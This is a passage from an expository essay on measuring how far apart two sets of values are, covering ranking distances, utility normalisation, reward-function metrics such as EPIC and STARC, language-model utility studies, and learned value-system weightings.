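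Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that the footrule is always at least the number of reversed pairs and at most twice that number. For Ana and Ben, the footrule of 4 lies between 3 and 6, and the footrule of 2 lies between 1 and 2. *Perspectival Disagreement* notes that the footrule is quicker to compute and can stand in for the number of reversed pairs. Aveni and colleagues prove similar inequalities for a wider family of distances.

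The inequality guarantees that if one measure shrinks to zero, so does the other, but a single change to a ranking can still lower one and raise the other. Suppose one person keeps the ranking a, b, c, d while another moves from d, b, c, a to c, d, a, b. The number of reversed pairs falls from 5 to 4, but the footrule rises from 6 to 8. At first only a and d are out of place, by three places each, and afterwards all four options are out of place by two.

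### Ties and missing comparisons

The footrule can handle ties by giving tied options the average of the places they occupy. If Ana came to regard a and b as equally good, each would have rank 1.5. Her footrule distance from Ben's ranking (b, a, c, d) would then halve from 2 to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and her Kemeny distance would halve from 1 to 0.5.

We count a tie as half a disagreement because counting only outright reversals would violate the triangle inequality, so the result would not be a distance. Ignoring ties does match one intuitive notion of disagreement, since someone who is indifferent between a library and a swimming pool has no quarrel with supporters of either. But suppose Ana prefers a to b, Ben prefers b to a, and Hugo is indifferent. Hugo would be at distance 0 from both Ana and Ben, while Ana and Ben would be at distance 1 from each other. Nor could we treat people at distance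 0 as a single point, as a pseudometric allows, because Hugo would have to be the same point as both Ana and Ben. If Ana became indifferent one year and preferred b to a the next, her distance from her previous year's position would be 0 each time, even though she had reversed her preference.

Cook, Kress and Seiford (1986), in *An axiomatic approach to distance on partial orderings*, extend Kemeny's approach to pairs that a person can't compare. Ties and incomparability both lie between the two ways of ordering a pair, so each is half a reversal from either order. A further condition sets the distance from incomparability to a tie equal to the distance from incomparability to an order. With it, the seven conditions again allow only one distance measure.

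So a person who can't compare staying in a poor democracy with emigrating to a rich autocracy is half a point from someone who considers them equally good, and also half a point from someone who prefers to stay. *Perspectival Disagreement* adapts a measure from the mathematician Kenneth Bogart that records ties and gaps in the same way, so it puts the first two people at distance zero. The article notes that this may not always be desirable. If some gaps are essential, a person who moves from a tie to a gap has changed her view, but the distance between her old and new rankings would be zero on this measure.

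The extra condition is less compelling than the others, though. It requires that being unable to compare two things be exactly as far from indifference as from a firm preference. One could argue that the undecided emigrant is closer to indifference, since neither attitude determines which country she should choose. The only formal answer to this objection is that the distance must be given some value.

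### Near-duplicates

The second shortcoming, treating all options alike, comes from neutrality and causes trouble whenever someone has to decide what counts as one option. Suppose a is a new library and b is a swimming pool, and the council lists each at three possible sites. There are now eight options and 28 pairs. Ana still prefers any library to any pool, Ben after reflection still prefers any pool to any library, and they rank the three sites for each building in the same order. Nine of the pairs consist of a library and a pool, and Ana and Ben disagree about all nine. Neither has changed their mind, but their Kemeny distance has risen from 1 pair in 6 to 9 in 28.

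The other measures change too. In the table, the footrule is given as a share of its maximum, which is 32 for eight options, and all menus of two or more options are assumed to be equally likely.

| | Before, 4 options | After, 4 options | Before, 8 options | After, 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny, share of pairs | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Footrule, share of maximum | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
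| Random menu | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Different favourites | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The random-menu distance after reflection more than doubles, because most menus drawn from the longer list contain both a library and a pool. Only the comparison of favourites is unaffected, and it was already too crude to detect any change.

For Ana and Ben, splitting options can't reverse the Kemeny verdict, because they already disagreed about the one pair they still dispute. In other cases it can. Suppose Ben had started from a, d, b, c, so that he and Ana disagreed about two pairs (b and d, c and d), and had then moved to b, a, c, d as before. With four options, the number of disputed pairs falls from 2 to 1, so the disagreement narrows. If the council lists the library at three sites and everything else once, the number rises from 2 to 3, so the same move widens the disagreement.

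One possible repair is to give less weight to swaps between similar options. Farnoud and colleagues propose this for other reasons, noting that Toronto and Calgary are both in Canada while Melbourne and Vienna are on different continents. It doesn't help here, because all nine disputes are between a library and a pool, which aren't similar. It would help if Ana and Ben ranked the three library sites differently.

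In the family of distances from Aveni and colleagues, each option can have its own importance, and a reversed pair adds the importance of both its options. If each library and each pool counts for a third, the nine disputes add up to 6 out of a possible 28, or 0.21, which is much closer to the original 0.17. The distance would return to exactly one sixth if we multiplied the two importances, so that each dispute counts for a ninth, and ignored pairs that differ only in their site. For the menu-based distance, the chance that Ana and Ben choose differently returns to 4/11 if the three sites for a building always come before the council together.

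All of these repairs need information that the rankings don't contain. Someone must say in advance which options are versions of the same thing, or how often they come up together. This is easy enough for a council's building plans but much harder for moral questions, where one person sees five forms of dishonesty and another sees five unrelated acts. Traditionalists and liberals will look far apart if a survey asks them to rank eight wrongs, six of them sexual, but the same people could look close together if those six were kinds of theft.

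## How far apart are two utility functions?

Ana and Ben moved closer together during their reflection as measured by the number of pairs they dispute, although each came to regard the other's favourite as nearly worthless. A distance between utility functions should reflect this drop in value, which a ranking doesn't record.

The obvious measure, adding up the differences between two people's scores for each option, is meaningless for raw scores because their zero and unit are arbitrary. Ana's scores before reflection could equally be 100, 90, 80 and 0, which represent the same preferences, yet the differences between these and her original scores add up to 267.3. The measure can also make opposite preferences look close. If we divide Ana's scores by a thousand and give an opponent the same numbers with a minus sign, the opponent ranks everything in the reverse order, yet the differences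 add up to only 0.0054. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes both points about reward functions, the form that utility functions take in reinforcement learning.

### Subtract, divide, compare

The usual remedy is to standardise each person's scores before comparing them. Subtracting a baseline from the scores removes the arbitrary zero, and dividing by a measure of their spread removes the arbitrary unit.

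Range normalisation subtracts the worst option's score from each score and divides by the gap between best and worst. Ana's and Ben's scores already run from 0 to 1, so it leaves them unchanged. Variance normalisation turns scores into z-scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Before reflection, Ana's mean was 0.675 and her standard deviation 0.396, so her score for a becomes (1 − 0.675) / 0.396 = 0.82.

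| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana before | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −1.70 |
| Ben before | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.82 | −1.70 |
| Ana after | 1.73 | −0.45 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| Ben after | −0.45 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.70 |

The correlation between two people is the average product of their z-scores. It is 1 if their preferences are identical, including in strength, and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

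Regret is another way to compare two utility functions. It is the utility one function assigns to its own best option minus the utility it assigns to the other function's best option. If Ben had chosen for both of them before reflection, he would have taken c. Ana scored c at 0.8 and her best option at 1, so her regret would have been 0.2. Ben's regret would also have been 0.2 if Ana had chosen, but two people's regrets need not be equal.

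| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed pairs | 3 | 1 |
| Summed difference, 0 to 1 scale | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Correlation | 0.94 | −0.19 |
| Regret from the other's favourite | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gap widened on the three measures that use the scores and narrowed on the one that uses only the order. The widening is real if the scores measure how much Ana and Ben care about the options. But the scores come from choices between gambles, and someone who dislikes risk will accept a middling option instead of a gamble even if she cares a great deal about her favourite. If Ana only became more willing to take risks, the last three rows are less reliable.

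The Pearson distance, √((1 − correlation) / 2), converts the correlation into a distance between 0 and 1. Simply subtracting the correlation from 1 doesn't give a true distance, because the result can break the triangle inequality. If the correlations between three people are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the gaps are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and 1.5 is more than 0.5 + 0.5. For Ana and Ben, the Pearson distance rises from 0.18 to 0.77.

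The square root works for a geometrical reason. With four options, subtracting the mean leaves three dimensions, and dividing by the spread then puts everyone who isn't completely indifferent on the surface of an ordinary sphere. If the sphere has radius 1, the Pearson distance is half the straight-line distance between two people. Measured from the centre, Ana and Ben were about 21 degrees apart before reflection and are about 101 degrees apart now.

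### What to divide by

The choice between range and variance has been discussed most fully in the literature on moral uncertainty, where people need to weigh moral theories whose units don't match. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation, which treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. Amartya Sen had already objected to the same rule for comparing different people's utilities. He pointed out that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as giving the worst option 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1.

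MacAskill and colleagues accept that Lockhart's rule needs a better defence than symmetry. They look for one in the idea of "equal say", that two equally probable theories should have equal influence on what a person does, but conclude that range normalisation fails this test.

Suppose two theories score the same ten options from 0 to 1. The first is absolutist and permits five options and forbids the others, so it scores five at 1 and five at 0. The second scores one option at 1, one at 0 and eight at 0.5. Most pairs of options differ by the full range under the absolutist theory, but only one pair does under the other. Variance normalisation corrects for this by dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.22, so the gap between best and worst becomes 2 units for the absolutist theory and about 4.5 for the other.

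Equating the ranges of two theories can have extreme effects. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory and 99% in a utilitarian one. The utilitarian scale runs from saving 10 billion lives to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. A murderer is at Sophie's door, and a lie would save her family. If she equates the ranges, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. She then shouldn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism falls to 0.000001%.

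They also offer two general arguments for variance, based on proofs by Owen Cotton-Barratt. The first measures a theory's influence by how far its scores lie from the nearest theory that scores all options the same, since such a theory has no influence on any decision. That distance is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of options, so equal influence requires equal variance. The second is based on voting power. Suppose we have no idea how a person's credence will be divided among theories, and we raise her credence in one theory slightly. Her decisions should improve, according to that theory, by the same amount whichever theory we picked, and only variance normalisation achieves this.

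These arguments are about how to share influence over a decision, whereas a distance measures how much two utility functions differ. The voting argument doesn't obviously carry over, but the argument from uniform theories does to some extent, because variance normalisation places everyone at the same distance from indifference. Any remaining gap between two people then reflects what they favour and not how large their numbers are. That is a reasonable property for a distance to have, but regret is easier to interpret under range normalisation than as a number of standard deviations. A regret of 0.9 on the 0 to 1 scale means that Ana loses 90% of what was at stake for her.

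Range normalisation is also unaffected by near-duplicates. If the council lists the library and the swimming pool at three sites each, Ana's best and worst scores stay the same, and so does her regret. But the correlation after reflection falls from −0.19 to −0.49, because the options that she and Ben disagree about now make up most of the list. MacAskill and colleagues address this problem by giving each option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size and leaves the variance unchanged. This requires a way to choose the sizes, as it did for rankings.

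Under either method, adding an option that everybody dreads can make two people look more alike. Suppose the council adds a plan e, and for both Ana and Ben the drop from their favourite to e is ten times the drop from their favourite to d. Their opinions of the first four options haven't changed, but their correlation after reflection rises from −0.19 to 0.99, and their regret falls from 90% of the range to 9%. In a sense the new figures are fair, because the two do agree about what matters most to them. But anyone who wants two people to look alike can get that result by adding a few options that both of them dread.

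So it matters which options count. MacAskill and colleagues lean towards normalising over the options available in a particular decision, though they say they aren't confident. One of their reasons is that nobody could work out the variance over every conceivable option. A distance between value states would then depend on which options are available, as the menu-based distance between rankings did.

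### Close to indifference

Removing an option can also change the result. Suppose the council drops d, which Ana and Ben both ranked last. Before reflection, Ana's scores for a, b and c were 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and Ben's were 0.8, 0.9 and 1. After range normalisation, hers become 1, 0.5 and 0, and his become 0, 0.5 and 1. Their correlation is −1, the lowest possible, so the Pearson distance is 1. After reflection, the correlation over the same three options is −0.42. Ana and Ben now start as complete opposites and move closer together, although they started close and moved apart when d was included.

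Ana and Ben barely cared which of a, b and c they got, but only their much lower scores for d showed this. Without d, dividing by the spread stretches their remaining preferences to fill the whole scale. When there are only two options, anyone who isn't exactly indifferent gives one a 1 and the other a 0, so two people with faint opposite preferences are as far apart as two people with strong ones.

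If someone is indifferent between all the options, the spread is zero and we can't divide by it. MacAskill and colleagues leave such a utility function as it is, and Skalse and colleagues put it at the centre of the sphere, equally far from every point on the surface. If a woman's slight preference for tea over coffee fades to nothing and then becomes a slight preference for coffee, her position on the sphere stays the same while the first preference fades, jumps to the centre when it disappears, and jumps to the opposite side when the new one appears. If her preference for tea instead halves every year without vanishing, she counts as having settled on preferring tea, although most people would say she is approaching indifference.

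Treating a faint preference and a strong one as the same is partly defensible. A person who slightly prefers tea to coffee makes the same choices between them, and between lotteries over them, as a person who strongly prefers tea. If value states are meant to capture only choices among these options, the two people are in the same state. To tell them apart, we need to compare the drinks with something outside the list of options, such as how far each person would walk for a cup of tea. A wider list allows that comparison, but extreme options on it can then outweigh the rest.

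### Regret as the standard

So far, the choice of distance has rested on intuitions about what looks close. Regret provides a way to test a distance. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) want the distance between two reward functions to be small if and only if it would be safe to optimise one in place of the other.

Regret from the other person's favourite captures only part of this, because Ben might choose something other than his favourite. Suppose he may replace option a with anything he likes at least as much. Before reflection, he might replace it with c, and Ana would lose 0.2. But he would also accept a lottery with an 80% chance of c and a 20% chance of d, because he values it at 0.8, the same as a. Ana values this lottery at 0.64, so she would lose 0.36, the most she could lose from any swap he would accept.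 After reflection, he would give up a for a 10% chance of b and a 90% chance of d. Ana values that lottery at 0.01, so she would lose 0.99. Her worst-case regret has therefore risen from 0.36 to 0.99.

A small distance between scores keeps this loss small. Before reflection, Ana's and Ben's scores for any option differed by at most 0.2, and so did their valuations of any lottery. When Ben accepts a swap, he may value the new lottery up to 0.2 more than Ana does and the old one up to 0.2 less. She can therefore lose at most 0.4, which is slightly above the actual worst case of 0.36.

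### From utility functions to reward functions

Many reinforcement learning systems learn a reward function from human choices, so researchers needed such a distance to judge how close the learned function is to what people wanted. The problem of arbitrary numbers is harder in their case.

A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step from situation s to situation s′ by action a. A policy is a rule for how to act in each situation. Its value J is the expected total reward from following it, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount γ is between 0 and 1. In this setting, people compare policies the way Ana and Ben compared options.

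Besides a change of unit, two changes to a reward function leave the order of all policies the same. The first, potential shaping, gives the agent a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back when the agent leaves, with an adjustment for the discount. Similarly, paying a traveller to enter Paris and charging him the same to leave gives him no reason to change his route. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns any number to each situation. Along any route, these amounts cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting point. The second change, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, an action that leads to sun or rain with equal probability is equally attractive whether the rewards are 10 and 0 or 5 each.

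Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of shaping, redistribution and a change of unit turns one into the other. The distance between them should therefore be zero in that case and positive otherwise.

Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, in 2020. It replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

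where E is an average over situations S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. If we add shaping to R, the terms in Φ cancel. EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the two adjusted reward functions. It makes no use of the environment's dynamics, that is, the probabilities with which each action leads to each new situation. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret from optimising the wrong reward function.

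Skalse and colleagues object that this limit depends on the size of the numbers in the reward function rather than on how much reward is at stake. If the best and worst policies are only slightly more than one unit apart, losing one unit is almost the worst possible result, even if the reward function contains numbers in the thousands. They also show that two reward functions can rank policies in exactly opposite orders and still have an EPIC distance close to zero. This can happen when both contain the same large component that redistribution could remove. The component doesn't affect which policy is better, but EPIC counts it as agreement.

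EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank policies the same way. Suppose both functions reward only one action in one situation. The action can lead to two results, and one function gives more reward for the first while the other gives more for the second. In any environment where these results can occur, both functions give the action a positive average reward. Both therefore rank policies by how often they take the action, but their EPIC distance is greater than zero.

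Blake Wulfe and colleagues introduced DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, in 2022. It draws the new situations in the adjustment from the environment's actual dynamics, so steps that never happen should affect it less. Skalse and colleagues show that such steps can still affect it. They construct an environment with three situations that always follow one another in a circle, and two reward functions that differ only on impossible steps, such as going round the circle backwards. Every policy has the same value under both reward functions, but the DARD distance between them is positive. Wulfe and colleagues gave no limit on regret.

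### What STARC guarantees

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of pseudometrics, all computed by subtracting, dividing and comparing. The subtraction step uses a canonicalisation function, a linear function c that picks one representative from each group of equivalent reward functions. The representative c(R) may differ from R only by shaping and redistribution, and two reward functions must have the same representative exactly when they differ only in those ways.

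One such rule starts from a fixed policy, such as acting at random. It replaces the reward for each action with how much better or worse it is to take that action once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy throughout. If there is only one situation, this amounts to subtracting the mean, as we did with Ana's scores. The next step divides the representative by a norm, one of a large class of measures of size. The square root of the sum of squares is a norm, and so is the gap between the best and worst policies, so the family includes both variance and range normalisation. The last step measures the distance between the results, for which Skalse and Abate use half the straight-line distance. For four options and a single situation, this equals the Pearson distance, so Ana and Ben are again 0.18 apart before reflection and 0.77 apart afterwards.

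Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance has two properties, soundness and completeness. Consider all the cases in which R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, so that someone guided by R₂ would be willing to switch from π₁ to π₂. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U, the same for all reward functions, such that the loss from any such switch satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

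The term in brackets is the gap between the best and worst policies according to R₁. If the distance is sound, a small value guarantees that the worst possible loss is a small share of that gap.

A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that at least one of these switches causes a loss of

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

Two reward functions that each give every policy the same value must also be at distance zero from each other. With a complete distance, a large value always means that somebody could lose a lot.

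Completeness is easiest to explain on the sphere. If two reward functions R₁ and R₂ point in different directions, there are always two policies that have equal value under R₂ but different values under R₁. The larger the angle between the reward functions, up to a right angle, the more value under R₁ can be lost when someone guided by R₂ switches from one policy to the other.

Any two pseudometrics that are both sound and complete must be bilipschitz equivalent, meaning each is at most a constant multiple of the other. To prove this, let w be the worst-case loss as a share of what is at stake. Because d₁ is complete, L₁ × d₁ is at most w, and because d₂ is sound, w is at most U₂ × d₂. So d₁ is at most (U₂ / L₁) × d₂, and swapping the two distances gives the reverse inequality. (If all policies have equal value under R₁, nothing is at stake, and the proof uses R₂'s losses instead.) If one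 of these distances shrinks to zero, the other therefore does too, as with the footrule and the Kemeny distance.

For Ana and Ben, the ratio of worst-case loss to Pearson distance was 2.0 before reflection and is now 1.3. By the theorem, this ratio stays between fixed limits for any two people who score the same four options.

Two equivalent distances can differ on whether a gap has widened or which of two people is closer to a third, because the constants relating them can be large. Skalse and colleagues therefore claim too much when they conclude that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions. The choice between range and variance normalisation still matters, although over a fixed finite list of options it can't affect whether a distance goes to zero.

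### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 pseudometrics on random environments, each with 32 situations and 4 actions. Two random reward functions are nearly always far apart, so they generated pairs and took 16 steps from one member of each pair to the other to get some close pairs as well. This gave 49,152 pairs. For each pair, they found the best policy for each reward function and calculated how much reward that policy would lose under the other function, as a share of the most it could lose. They averaged the two losses and checked how well each pseudometric predicted the average.

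| | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC, original version | 0.778 |
| DARD, original version | 0.782 |
| STARC, same norm as EPIC and DARD | 0.856 |
| STARC, sums of absolute values instead of squares | 0.873 |
| EPIC's adjustment with badly chosen norms | 0.052 |

The measure in the last row divides each reward function by its largest entry after weighting each entry by how likely that step is, then compares the results by their largest unweighted difference. With these two norms, EPIC's adjustment predicts almost nothing.

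STARC's adjustment beat EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms tested, which is good evidence that removing redistribution helps. Setting the unit, by dividing by a norm, matters even more than adjusting the baseline. Without division, STARC's adjustment reached a correlation of at most 0.171, while dividing by EPIC's norm with no adjustment reached 0.618.

The versions of STARC that include division scored between 0.707 and 0.873, even though they are all bilipschitz equivalent. The highest score in the experiment, 0.876, went to a distance that removes shaping but not redistribution, and so isn't a STARC distance. The experiment also measured the regret from best policies, whereas the theorems are about the worst case over all policies. The experiment therefore supports STARC as a practical tool but tests its guarantee only indirectly.

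The proofs behind the guarantee assume a finite number of situations and actions. In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be poor. Skalse and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot arm, where distances can range from 0 to 2. A reward function and a shaped copy of it should be at distance 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. The estimate for a reward function and its exact opposite was about 1.7 instead of 2. These estimates were in the right order, which is enough for ranking candidates. But they would be useless for finding out whether two sets of values are converging, because this kind of noise would keep the estimated distance well above 0 even if the true distance had fallen to 0.

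STARC distances also depend on the environment. Two people who want different things from a technology that doesn't exist yet may be at distance zero today and far apart once someone invents it. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because one can compute the distance for the environment in which the system will operate. But people who reflect on their values over decades don't know what their future environment will be.

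The focus on the worst case is also debatable. A worst-case measure counts switches that nobody would propose, like the lottery that gave Ana the equivalent of a 1% chance of her favourite. This makes sense for a powerful optimiser, which may find the one policy on which two reward functions disagree. For two neighbours on a council, average regret over the decisions they are likely to face seems more informative.

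Later work has mostly studied how easily small errors lead to large distances. Skalse and Abate use STARC to study systems that infer a person's values from behaviour. Such a system needs a model of how behaviour reflects values, which might assume that people usually choose what they value most but make random mistakes. They find that a very small error in this model can lead to a very wrong reward function. When convergence is measured from behaviour, the measured distance between two people may therefore come from how their habits depart from the model.

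Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward function can fit its training data well and still lead to large regret, because optimising it takes the agent into situations that the data rarely covered. They prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error there are realistic data sets on which the guarantee fails. Similarly, two people whose scores agree on the questions in a survey may score very differently the options that either would choose if free to pick any.

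### Do language models' utilities grow alike?

The same tools can test whether the values of AI systems are converging. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models which outcome they preferred in many pairs of possible outcomes, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. They then compared these functions by cosine similarity and found that more capable models, as measured by a broad test of knowledge, had more similar utilities, a pattern they call utility convergence.

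Cosine similarity multiplies two lists of scores option by option, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. The result doesn't depend on the unit of the scores, but it does depend on where zero is set. For Ana and Ben after reflection, it is 0.20 if their worst option has a score of 0 and −0.19 if their mean score is 0. Setting the mean to 0 makes it equal to the correlation. Like the correlation, it also depends on which outcomes are listed. If the list includes many outcomes that almost any sensible model would rate as terrible, the similarities will be high however differently the models rate the rest.

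Mazeika and colleagues' result is a kind of narrowing, since it concerns the gap between models. They compared models at different levels of ability and didn't follow any one model over time, so the result can't show whether a model's values settle.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, cast doubt on the preferences language models express, which they found can change with the format of the question. They also criticise experiments that force a model to pick one of two options, because a model that would have called them equal then appears to prefer one.

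Some of the apparent convergence could come from weaker models answering less consistently. Suppose two weak models have the same underlying utilities, but 40% of the variance in each list of fitted scores is random noise. The correlation between the lists will be about 0.6. If two stronger models share those utilities and only 10% of the variance is noise, their correlation will be about 0.9. The stronger pair looks more alike only because its answers are more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models have more coherent preferences, so this explanation is plausible. One could test it by questioning each model twice, in different formats, and checking whether the similarity between models still rises after correcting for how well each model agrees with itself.

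## How far apart are two weightings of the same values?

Elena scored lentils, chicken and beef exactly as Farid did, so any distance between their utility functions is zero, even though she cares only about the climate and he cares only about animals. A distance that distinguishes them has to compare their groundings and weights, the two parts of the model used in recent computational work on learning people's values.

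In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) define an alignment function as a function that scores every option by how well it serves one value. A grounding function is the list of alignment functions, one for each value. An agent's value system is an ordering of the options, with ties allowed, that the agent builds by combining these scores. The definition allows any combining rule, but their learning method assumes a weighted sum. The weights are never negative, and we can scale them to sum to 1.

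In this definition the value system is the ordering, and the weights are only one way to represent it. The example is a driver choosing between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower highway. The scores are negative because the time and fuel used count against a route.

| | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 |

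If efficiency matters twice as much to the driver as sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway. She takes the highway, although the city scores better on efficiency. If we record fuel in a unit twice as large, the sustainability scores halve. With the same weights, the totals become −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the highway, so she drives through the city. "Twice as much" therefore has no definite meaning until we fix the units.

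### Same weights, opposite rankings

Ines and Jack are deciding how their firm should divide a bonus among the staff. Both give fairness a weight of 0.7 and simplicity 0.3. Ines thinks a fair division gives everyone an equal share, while Jack thinks it gives people what they deserve for their work.

| | Equal shares | Half and half | By output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, according to Ines | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
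| Fairness, according to Jack | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Simplicity, according to both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ines's total | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Jack's total | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The distance between their weights is zero, but they disagree about the order of every pair of options.

An observer who assumed that everyone shares Ines's grounding would also misread Jack's weights. On her grounding, equal shares come first whatever the weights, so no weighting reproduces his ranking. The closest fit gives fairness a weight of zero, so the observer would conclude that Jack doesn't care about it. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) analyse a similar problem in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They show that systems that infer people's values from behaviour can make systematic errors if they neglect differences in people's concepts, and propose inferring concepts and values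 together.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that agents understand the values similarly enough to share one grounding. They cite medicine, where people often broadly agree on what values such as autonomy mean, but acknowledge that this agreement can't be taken for granted.

### Different weights, same ranking

With the original units, the driver prefers the highway whenever her weight on efficiency is below 8/11, or about 0.73. Drivers with weights of 0.7 and 0.75 therefore take different routes, while drivers with weights of 0.1 and 0.7 take the same one, even though their weights are twelve times as far apart.

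Different weightings can also lead to the same choices when there are many routes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network and tried to recover their weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency from the routes they took. One driver's true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The method inferred 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, which led to the same route as the true weights from every starting point, apart from ties. Time and fuel use rise and fall together on these roads, so weight can move between efficiency and sustainability without changing the best route.

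Two of the simulated drivers had nearly opposite priorities. One gave 0.67 to efficiency and nothing to sustainability, the other did the reverse, and both gave 0.33 to comfort. Their trips had almost the same average fuel cost (6.80 and 6.77) and time cost (4.82 and 4.81). But they might well choose differently if the city opened a fast route that took a lot of fuel to drive. This is a reason to keep the weights in the value state even when they make little difference today.

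### Comparing people by their orderings

Most of this work compares the orderings that weights produce instead of measuring the distance between the weights themselves. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) defines discordance as the share of pairs in a sample on which two orderings disagree. This resembles the Kemeny distance expressed as a share of pairs, except that a pair tied in one ordering but not in the other counts as a full disagreement.

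They describe a society by one shared grounding and several clusters of people, with a set of weights for each cluster. Three measures assess the description:

- Coherence is the average share of people's judgements about single values, such as which route is more comfortable, that the grounding gets right.
- Representativeness is the average share of a person's choices that the weights of their cluster get right.
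- Conciseness is the discordance between the two most similar clusters.

Adding clusters tends to raise representativeness and lower conciseness. The method favors a high ratio of conciseness to the share of choices the clusters get wrong, while prioritizing coherence.

The data came from 388 Swiss train travellers, who each made nine choices between two routes. A single set of weights matched 80.7% of an average traveller's choices, and three clusters matched 84.5%. The figures below are averages over ten runs.

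| Travellers in cluster | Time | Cost | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

The two most similar clusters disagreed about 43% of the pairs. (The paper's text gives 46.1%, but only 43% fits the ratio it reports.) The 43% depends on the routes in the survey, and would be lower if more pairs had one route that was better in every way.

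The method was not given the purpose of the trips, yet 23% of the time-focused cluster were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. This is some evidence that the clusters reflect real differences. The large weight on comfort is harder to trust. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and less time between trains. In the 28% of comparisons where these conflicted, they left the definition of comfort to be fitted by the model. With a single cluster, almost all the weight went to comfort, and they suspect this happened because the definition could be adjusted to match the travellers' choices. Some of the "comfort" weight may therefore reflect something other than comfort.

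Even a shared grounding can be hard to learn. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to sequences of decisions and tested it on simulated agents that all had the same grounding. In a driving task with 28 agents, the learned grounding got about 88% of comparisons right for safety but only 75% for comfort. Errors of this size could easily be mistaken for disagreement between people.

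### What a joint distance would need

Orderings leave out the reasons, so they can't distinguish Elena from Farid. A distance that covers both groundings and weights could, but it has to account for the arbitrary units of the scores. Doubling every score on one value and halving its weight, without rescaling the other values, leaves all the totals unchanged.

One simple candidate compares how much each value contributes to each option's total. For each value, it sets the worst option's score to 0, then multiplies every score by the value's weight. The distance between two people is the sum of the differences between their results, over all values and options. Changes of unit now cancel out. Ines and Jack differ by 0.7 on equal shares and by 0.7 on payment by output, so they are 1.4 apart, all of it under fairness. Elena and Farid are 3 apart, even though their totals are identical.

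This distance still depends on someone deciding which of one person's values correspond to which of another's. If Jack said "desert" instead of "fairness", and we treated that as a separate value, his distance from Ines would rise from 1.4 to 2.1 without either of them changing their mind. The distance also leaves out how people ground values to which they give no weight. Elena's view of which dinner is worst for animals doesn't affect the distance, though it would matter a great deal if she began to care about animals.

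*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) combines many value systems into a consensus in two separate steps. The first finds the grounding with the smallest total distance from everybody's groundings, and the second does the same for preferences between values. Because the steps are separate, no one has to decide how large a difference in grounding equals a given difference in weight.

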